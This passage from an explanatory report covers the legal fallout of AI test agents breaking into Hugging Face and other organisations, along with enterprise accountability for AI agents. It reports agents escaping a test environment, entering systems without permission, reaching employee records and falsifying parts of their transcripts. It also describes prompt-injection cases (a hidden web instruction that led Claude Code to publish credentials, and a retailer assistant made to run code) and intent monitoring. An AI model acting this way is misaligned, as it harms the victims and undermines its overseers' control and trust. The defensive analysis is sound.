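In a product liability claim, the injured party has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but usually not that the maker was careless. Such a claim fits the break-in poorly because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage, and it was using both models itself. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the limits on the scope of product liability.

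The European Union's new product liability directive has similar limits. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if they refuse or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That should help someone whose AI assistant deletes their family photographs, but it wouldn't help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover data used solely for professional purposes.

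A contract claim is more promising than it first appears, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. Hugging Face would have to prove that its terms prohibited the access, that they bound OpenAI when its agents came in by another route, and that any cap on damages didn't apply. Cameron cites a warning from the law firm Vorys that standard liability and indemnity clauses weren't written with autonomous agents in mind, and that running a system with relaxed safeguards may increase a company's exposure.

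Contracts also matter when a test involves several companies. Meta said that Irregular, which tests its models, had accidentally given one of them internet access, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. What the two companies agreed beforehand may determine which of them pays for any damage.

Victims may share the blame. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI's agents first used a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI could argue that this customer should bear part of the loss. The argument would be weaker against Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intruders.

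### Who has to report a break-in, and when

The deadlines for reporting a break-in don't depend on whether the intruder was human. The main ones are:

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK GDPR | Whoever is responsible for the data | Breach of personal data | 72 hours, where feasible |
| EU NIS2 directive | Organisations in certain important sectors | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report in a month |
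| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Active exploitation of a flaw in the product | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report 14 days after a fix |
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's data breach law | Businesses holding the data | Breach of residents' personal information | 30 days to tell those affected |
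| US securities rules | Listed companies | Material incident | Four business days after judging it material |

Most of the reporting deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem. Under the GDPR, it can send the details in stages, so Hugging Face could have reported before it knew who the attacker was. HSF Kramer adds that Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in July, is set to widen the country's reporting duties.

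The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, two months after the attack. It would apply to the maker of a product whose flaw the agents exploited, such as the software they used to get out of the test environment, if the product was on sale in the EU. But the Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. If the maker accepts that nobody at OpenAI meant harm, it could argue it has nothing to report. Regulators would have good reason to reject this argument, because the maker's other customers are in the same danger regardless of intent.

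Only the AI Act puts a duty on the company whose model did the damage, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that part of the Act since 2 August. The duty may still not cover the break-in, because a serious incident has to involve consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model that isn't yet on the market, and this exemption may apply to the research model.

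No federal law in the United States requires companies to report incidents with internal models, according to Covino and colleagues. California, Illinois and New York have their own AI laws, but the researchers think this incident was probably below the reporting thresholds in all three states. In California, for example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Where one of these laws applies, the company has to provide little more than a summary.

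Victims have strict deadlines for reporting a break-in, but these are of little use if the victim doesn't know about it. For example, organisations that hadn't noticed break-ins by Anthropic's models could hardly have reported them until Anthropic told them, and in most places no law clearly required Anthropic to do so.

### Complaints, subpoenas and lawsuits

Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI when OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

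The statement makes a prosecution less likely, but it doesn't settle the legal question. The CFAA requires intentional access, and someone can intentionally break into a computer without wishing anyone harm. Prosecutors can also bring a case without the victim's agreement. Still, no charge, settlement or claim by Hugging Face had become public by early December. Delangue publicly asked for transparency and computing resources, not damages.

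Weil sees few practical obstacles to a claim by Hugging Face. OpenAI has identified itself, has described in writing its decision to weaken the safeguards, and can afford to pay. Voss concludes that Hugging Face doesn't want to sue. Its reluctance is understandable, since its business depends on AI developers, but it leaves the law unclear for victims with less money and fewer friends in the industry.

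On 4 August, during the conference, Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, including the notes its agents had left. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko (2026), *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had then subpoenaed the company, a year after approving its conversion to a for-profit structure.

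#### The non-profit's case

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST is asking only for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access to computers, not for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

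LASST's first difficulty is that it wasn't the victim. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private party sue only if it has lost money or property, so LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives LASST a reasonable chance on this point.

The second difficulty is intent. LASST relies on California's own anti-hacking law, which covers people who act "knowingly". Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges both that the agents knew they had no permission and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't prove what the staff knew. LASST therefore has much the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor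 would, although in a civil case it only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true.

#### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided much of that problem when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing.

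Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. For the nuisance claim, the state can rely on what OpenAI knew about its models and its test environment. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The claim about misleading the public concerns statements made by people at OpenAI, so the agents' state of mind is irrelevant. However, the state will have to persuade a court that public nuisance law covers a risk to computer systems.

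The complaint also goes well beyond Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. If this is accurate, employees of companies that few people have connected with the case may have the best claims for damages.

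The state is asking for fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000, but they could be far larger if it counted every person OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which would probably cost the company more than the fines.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was being singled out over a problem that other major AI firms also had, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened (Farrell (2026), *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support the first claim. They may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard of care, but they don't amount to a legal defence. As for transparency, the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's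 subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### Proposals for closing the gap

Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. To prove recklessness, they would normally have to show that a person knew of the risk and unreasonably took it.

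OpenAI's on-call staff in June knew more about the danger than the leaders who handled the response in July, but they presumably had less authority. An offence based on recklessness could punish those staff and miss the people who designed the training, much as the safety driver was the one punished in the Uber case. An offence based on negligence would also cover people who ought to have known about the danger. But criminal law seldom punishes carelessness unless somebody dies, and the industry hasn't yet agreed on what counts as careful testing. Companies might also respond by testing less and then releasing models whose abilities they don't know.

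Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts already apply this to activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Weil would also require insurance from the time a company starts using a model internally, because a requirement that began at public release would not have covered this break-in. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, similarly argues for treating advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity.

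Strict liability gives a company a financial reason to take precautions that cost less than the damage they are expected to prevent. Suppose a test has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage to outsiders, and $50,000 of extra monitoring would halve that chance. The monitoring would cut the expected damage from $200,000 to $100,000, so under strict liability the company would save money on average by paying for it. Under negligence, the company has a financial reason to pay only if a court would consider the monitoring part of reasonable care, and nobody yet knows whether a court would. Strict liability also gives a company less reason to avoid learning about a danger, because ignorance wouldn't reduce what it has to pay.

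Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Strict liability would therefore probably require legislation. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to an argument against relying on the courts at all. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas thinks the norms around AI are too new for existing liability law and that different rules in each state would put small developers at a disadvantage. The concern about new norms applies mainly to negligence, where a court has to decide what reasonable care is. Strict liability avoids that question, but the concern about small developers remains because compulsory insurance would be hardest on them. Insurers would also have little past data for setting prices.

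A third proposal is to attribute an agent's acts to the people behind it. In "The Phantom Agent", a Stanford paper that Voss describes, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts have always inferred intent, and sometimes invented it, to decide who should answer for an act. A court could do the same for AI without making the agent a legal person. That seems reasonable for compensation, since companies already pay for things their employees did without any manager knowing. It is harder to justify in criminal law, because a person could go to prison for a decision that only a model made. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered punishing the AI itself and concluded that it wasn't worth doing, because smaller legal changes and more civil liability would bring most of the benefit.

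Covino and colleagues want standard rules for reporting incidents with internal models, including what a report should contain, who should receive it and how soon. A federal duty is unlikely for now because the administration opposes prescriptive rules. An agency that received every report would also soon have a backlog like the CVE Program's; Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of agents misbehaving. A narrower duty could apply only when an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, regardless of intent. Victims could then start protecting themselves and meeting their own deadlines. The duty couldn't help when the developer misses an intrusion, as Anthropic did for months.

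## Who is responsible for AI agents inside a company

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in concern a company that builds AI models. Far more companies only use such models, and if one of their agents does harm, they have to work out who on their staff should answer for it. David Weston raised this problem at Black Hat, though his main argument was that AI is ending the scarcity of serious flaws. According to WeLiveSecurity's summary, he said AI agents log in, use tools and inherit permissions as employees do, but without the oversight, policy and governance that would make them accountable.

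Microsoft, Weston's employer, sells software that provides part of the remedy. According to *James Oleinik on Identity and Observability for Enterprise AI Agents* (Allen, 2026), Microsoft's Entra software gives each managed agent its own identity, which a company can control much as it controls an employee's account.

Some speakers disliked the comparison with employees. SC Media's *AI isn't the problem, we are* quotes one of them, McDaniel, as saying that "nothing that's not human should have a password". McDaniel complained that companies give agents access to sensitive information without checking what the agents are trying to do. The comparison also fails on discipline. A manager can question or fire an employee who pays a fraudulent invoice, but an agent has nothing to lose, so a person has to answer for it and needs a record of what it did.

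### How the record gets lost

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Maria, who runs the accounts department, tells it to pay every approved invoice under $5,000 by Friday. The IT department has let the agent use Maria's bank login to save time. The agent uses an account it shares with five other programs for the supplier database.

On Wednesday, an email arrives that seems to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The agent updates the database and pays a genuine invoice for $4,800 into the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. Three weeks later, the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

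| Step | What happened | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Maria told the agent to pay approved invoices | Nothing, because the agent's software deletes conversations after 14 days |
| New bank details | The agent believed the email | Someone or something using the shared account made the change |
| Payment | The agent paid $4,800 | Maria paid $4,800 |

Maria authorised the agent to pay approved invoices. No one authorised it to change a supplier's bank details, but she can't prove that from these records, and the investigators can't tell which of six programs made the change.

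The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this problem the "attribution gap". It suggests that companies ask which agents are running, what access they have, who authorised that access, and whether they can revoke it immediately. Maria's company would struggle to say who authorised the access. IT set up the accounts and Maria gave the instruction, but nobody decided that the agent should be able to redirect a payment.

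Flaws in the software that runs an agent can also make the record wrong. In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, Chris Wysopal describes a Black Hat talk on CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent software from companies including Amazon and Google. The software accepted instructions that looked like a model's without checking where they came from. In some cases the model had never run, so there was no decision by the agent for an investigator to explain.

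### The open server and the shopping assistant

An agent like Maria's needs a connection to the bank and the database. Many companies provide this connection through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for linking models to tools and data. Anyone who can use such a server may be able to use whatever it connects to.

In the discussion that Cybersecurity Dive published, Alissa Irei of TechTarget recounted a story from staff in the conference's network operations centre. They told her that a Fortune 500 company had set up an MCP server for its internal AI projects without any authorisation, and that the server was sending its access token, which works much like a password, unencrypted. They also said they had full access to the company's security tools and "could have erased everything". The story is second-hand and the company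 is anonymous, so outsiders can't check how far the access went.

The other case is better documented. Netanel Rubin and Dan Avraham of Rein Security gave a briefing about a large US retailer's AI shopping assistant. The retailer used a second AI model to screen out requests that weren't about shopping, but the screening didn't cover everything a user could type. According to Calpouzos, who calls the retailer a grocery chain, the researchers got the assistant to run code of their choice on the retailer's server.

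Rousseau's preview of the briefing said the researchers had also taken customer data. Rein's own account, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, says they accessed no user data outside their own test session. Rein told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March 2026, a day after finding them. The account says the retailer still hadn't fixed them on 16 July, 125 days later.

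Calpouzos doubts that a chatbot for finding products needs to run arbitrary code. Somebody at the retailer gave it that ability, perhaps without realising, just as somebody at the Fortune 500 company put a server online without a login. It is unclear from either account who approved the set-up, or whether anyone did.

### What accountability requires

A company can't assign responsibility for agents it doesn't know about, so theCUBE Research's *Black Hat 2026* recommends starting with an inventory that lists each agent's purpose, owner, identity and access. The owner should come from the part of the business that the agent works for. In the example, the owner is Maria, because she is responsible for paying suppliers whether a person or a program does the work. If she leaves, the company has to name a new owner, or the agent becomes what theCUBE Research calls "orphaned", with working access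 and nobody overseeing it.

Naming an owner can go wrong if the company mainly wants somebody to blame. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* reports that Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that staff may lose their jobs over a breach by an agent even though such breaches come from "a cascade of failures". Firing Maria would not stop the IT department from sharing logins. If she is responsible for the agent, she also needs the power to deny it access and stop it.

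Giving the agent its own accounts at the bank and in the database would fix the most misleading entries in the table. The bank's record would then show that the agent made the payment, and the database would show that the agent changed the details.

The agent should also have no more access than its job requires. Security teams call this least privilege, and some now add "least agency". TechTarget's *How the AEGIS framework mitigates agentic AI risks* explains that least privilege limits which resources someone can reach, while least agency limits which decisions an agent can make and act on. Maria's agent needs to read suppliers' bank details but not to decide when to change them. theCUBE Research adds that two permissions can each be reasonable but dangerous together. For the same reason, many companies don't let the employee who sets up suppliers also pay them.

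Instructing the agent is a weak way to enforce such a limit, because a fraudster may be able to get the agent to ignore the instruction. Calpouzos recommends a deterministic control, meaning ordinary software with fixed rules. For example, the payment system could block payments to newly changed bank details until a person had phoned the supplier on its old number.

Requiring a person to approve every payment may not make payments safer. If Maria had to approve 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds for each. Futurium's opinion piece *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* calls this kind of approval "human-as-shield", because the signature assigns liability to a person who can't have properly checked the work. If the agent asked only about changed bank details, perhaps four times a day, Maria would have time to phone each supplier.

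Logs need to come from a source other than the agent's own explanation. Wysopal points out that a model's account of why it acted can be convincing but reveals little about what happened inside the application. He wants a record of the event that authorised each sensitive action, the identity that carried it out and the details of the request. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some of their transcripts, which is another reason to rely on records that an agent can't edit. Maria's company also needs to keep its logs for much longer than 14 days, because suppliers may take weeks to notice a missing payment.

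theCUBE Research recommends reassessing an agent when the model behind it changes materially. The agent's name, login and permissions may all stay the same after an upgrade, although a different model is now making the decisions. It is a bit like letting a new employee start work with a predecessor's badge and no interview.

### Monitoring intent

Jeff Pollard and Heidi Shey of Forrester argued in their briefing that these controls leave a gap because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. They want security teams to monitor whether the agent is still pursuing the goal somebody authorised.

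Forrester's *Intent Is the New Epicenter of Agentic Security* divides intent into layers, including why the company deployed the agent, what a person in a given role may ask of it, what the user wants, and what the agent chose to do. A mismatch between layers can be harmless or even useful, but it can also be a warning. Maria wanted to clear a pile of approved invoices, and the agent's plan included changing a supplier's bank details. A monitor that compared her goal with the agent's plan could have held the payment.

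Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so a monitor can flag legitimate changes. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, one task a month is harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a month with 20 working days, staff would check about 200 false alarms to find one harmful task. At half an hour each, that would take 100 hours. Forrester itself accepts that understanding intent is harder than detecting harmful behaviour, and that many companies lack the resources to reconstruct what their agents were trying to do.

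A test at the games company Roblox shows why intent monitoring is still attractive. Wysopal reports that a hidden instruction on a web page led Claude Code to publish some of the company's credentials. Roblox's security software registered only a normal program making a normal network request. A monitor with access to the agent's task might have detected that nobody had asked it to publish anything. Roblox chose to rely mostly on limits outside the model, such as isolated environments and network controls that can cut off important systems. That seems the better place to start, because a fixed rule is cheaper and more reliable when a company can say in advance what an agent must never do. The company can then use intent monitoring to look for harm that nobody thought to forbid.

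Forrester also found it unclear who is responsible for the problem. All week, attendees conflated AI security, AI governance, compliance and general technology governance, and vendors used the same words for very different controls. Forrester warned that without more precision, "securing intent" would become ordinary monitoring under a new name. This is an impression from people who attended, and Forrester sells advice on this subject, but it fits the two cases above, in which no one is visibly responsible.

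theCUBE Research has a workable answer to the ownership question: the security team sets and enforces the controls, while the business department remains accountable for the process and its outcome. Intent monitoring needs both, because the security team can run the monitor but only somebody like Maria can explain what the agent is supposed to be doing. Villamil (2026), in *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA*, reports that the analyst Jon Oltsik also expects companies to need AI governance specialists who follow changing regulations. Such specialists could help, as long as the other departments don't treat the problem as solved once somebody has the job title.

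### Old failures with higher stakes

In the discussion where Irei described the open server, Eric Geller of Cybersecurity Dive called the case "a traditional security failure" that happened to involve an AI tool. He thinks intruders can do far more damage when AI is involved because companies want to connect it to everything. Becky Bracken of Dark Reading added that the remedies are familiar, such as knowing what is on the network and keeping its parts separate.

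Large companies have said much the same. Microsoft writes that AI magnifies security fundamentals and doesn't replace them, and that weak identity controls and excessive permissions become much more dangerous with AI. Alissa Abdullah, Mastercard's deputy chief security officer, told a press briefing at Black Hat that many organisations were racing to adopt AI while "still dealing with baseline problems".

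A later break-in supports Geller. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server so that customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. David (2026) reports in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that an attacker used a flaw in the server to read session tokens, which keep users logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. David draws a lesson "older than AI", that every new connection gives attackers another way in. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only published evidence is the timing of entries in its logs.

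Geller's view fits the open server completely and the shopping assistant fairly well, since the retailer could have prevented the worst outcome by not letting the assistant run code. It fits Roblox less well, because the agent there had a legitimate reason to read the page and a legitimate internet connection, but misjudged whose instructions to follow. Employees fall for tricks too, but few of them read as many strangers' messages as an agent can while having access to company systems. Calpouzos left the conference convinced that no amount of prompting or screening can make an agent completely safe from persuasion. The old controls are therefore still the right ones, but companies should set them on the assumption that a stranger will eventually persuade the agent to do something it shouldn't.

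### How many companies have these controls

Good figures are scarce, and most come from firms that sell advice. Forrester's survey from late 2025 found that 50 per cent of organisations were piloting AI agents. AgentScout's *AI Governance Gap Widens* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 42 per cent of companies considered themselves prepared on AI strategy but only 30 per cent on governance. These figures don't measure how many companies have given each agent an owner, an identity or a way to stop it. TechRepublic's *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* reports that every major security vendor launched an "agent governance" product that year, which is better evidence of what vendors expect to sell than of what their customers have in place.

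Scans of MCP servers on the internet check whether a server requires a login and whether it uses OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password.

| Scan | Servers checked | No login at all | No OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | 7,973 | 41% | 70% |
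| Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design* | 414 | Not reported | 92% |
| Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* | 8,774 | 53% | Not reported |

The scans used different methods, so the higher figure in Aleinikov's December post isn't evidence that security got worse after the Zhou study in May. A server without OAuth may have other protection, such as a fixed key.

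These percentages probably overstate the danger to established businesses. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. Padilla found that 41.6 per cent of the 464 servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. But one open server that Zhou and colleagues examined was an internal company system that let anyone who connected read more than 5,000 customer records. A login didn't guarantee safety either. All 119 servers using OAuth that the team could fully test had at least one flaw in how they implemented it.

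This is partly due to the MCP standard. Its first version, meant mainly for programs on a single machine, didn't require a login. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes since. Padilla adds that OAuth is still optional under the standard.

### Whether a company can switch an agent off

Tony Anscombe of WeLiveSecurity says the remedy for AI that isn't under control is to "switch it off and re-task it with the correct controls in place". This is good advice for a company that has noticed a problem and is willing to act, but the cases from 2026 suggest that companies often don't notice the problem or are unwilling to fix it.

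The Fortune 500 company had apparently not noticed that its server was open, and Roblox's security software detected nothing wrong. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. OpenAI received a warning, but its staff let the agents continue. The retailer had a detailed report for four months and, according to Rein, did not fix the flaws. It hasn't publicly explained its decision, but it may have thought the assistant was too useful to turn off.

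Suppose the invoice agent pays one fraudulent invoice of $4,800 every working day, and the accounts department compares its payments with suppliers' statements once a month. By the time anyone notices, the agent has made 20 fraudulent payments, worth $96,000. Switching the agent off instantly wouldn't recover any of that money. Weekly checks would cut the loss to $24,000. The rule about phoning suppliers before paying into new accounts could prevent the whole loss, even if nobody suspected the agent.

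Switching off an agent may not end the danger either. If an intruder has copied its access token, as anyone watching the Fortune 500 server's traffic could have done, the token may keep working after the agent stops. The company also has to cancel the agent's credentials and save its logs before anyone deletes them. It needs another way to do the agent's work, too. Maria will hesitate to switch the agent off if nobody else in the department remembers how to pay 400 invoices a day, so she should test the shutdown at a quiet time before an emergency requires it.

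The second half of Anscombe's advice, about the correct controls, is therefore more useful than the first, provided companies follow it before something goes wrong. Some of those controls can work even when nobody is paying attention. For example, if an agent's access expired every 90 days unless its owner renewed it, an orphaned agent would lose access within three months.
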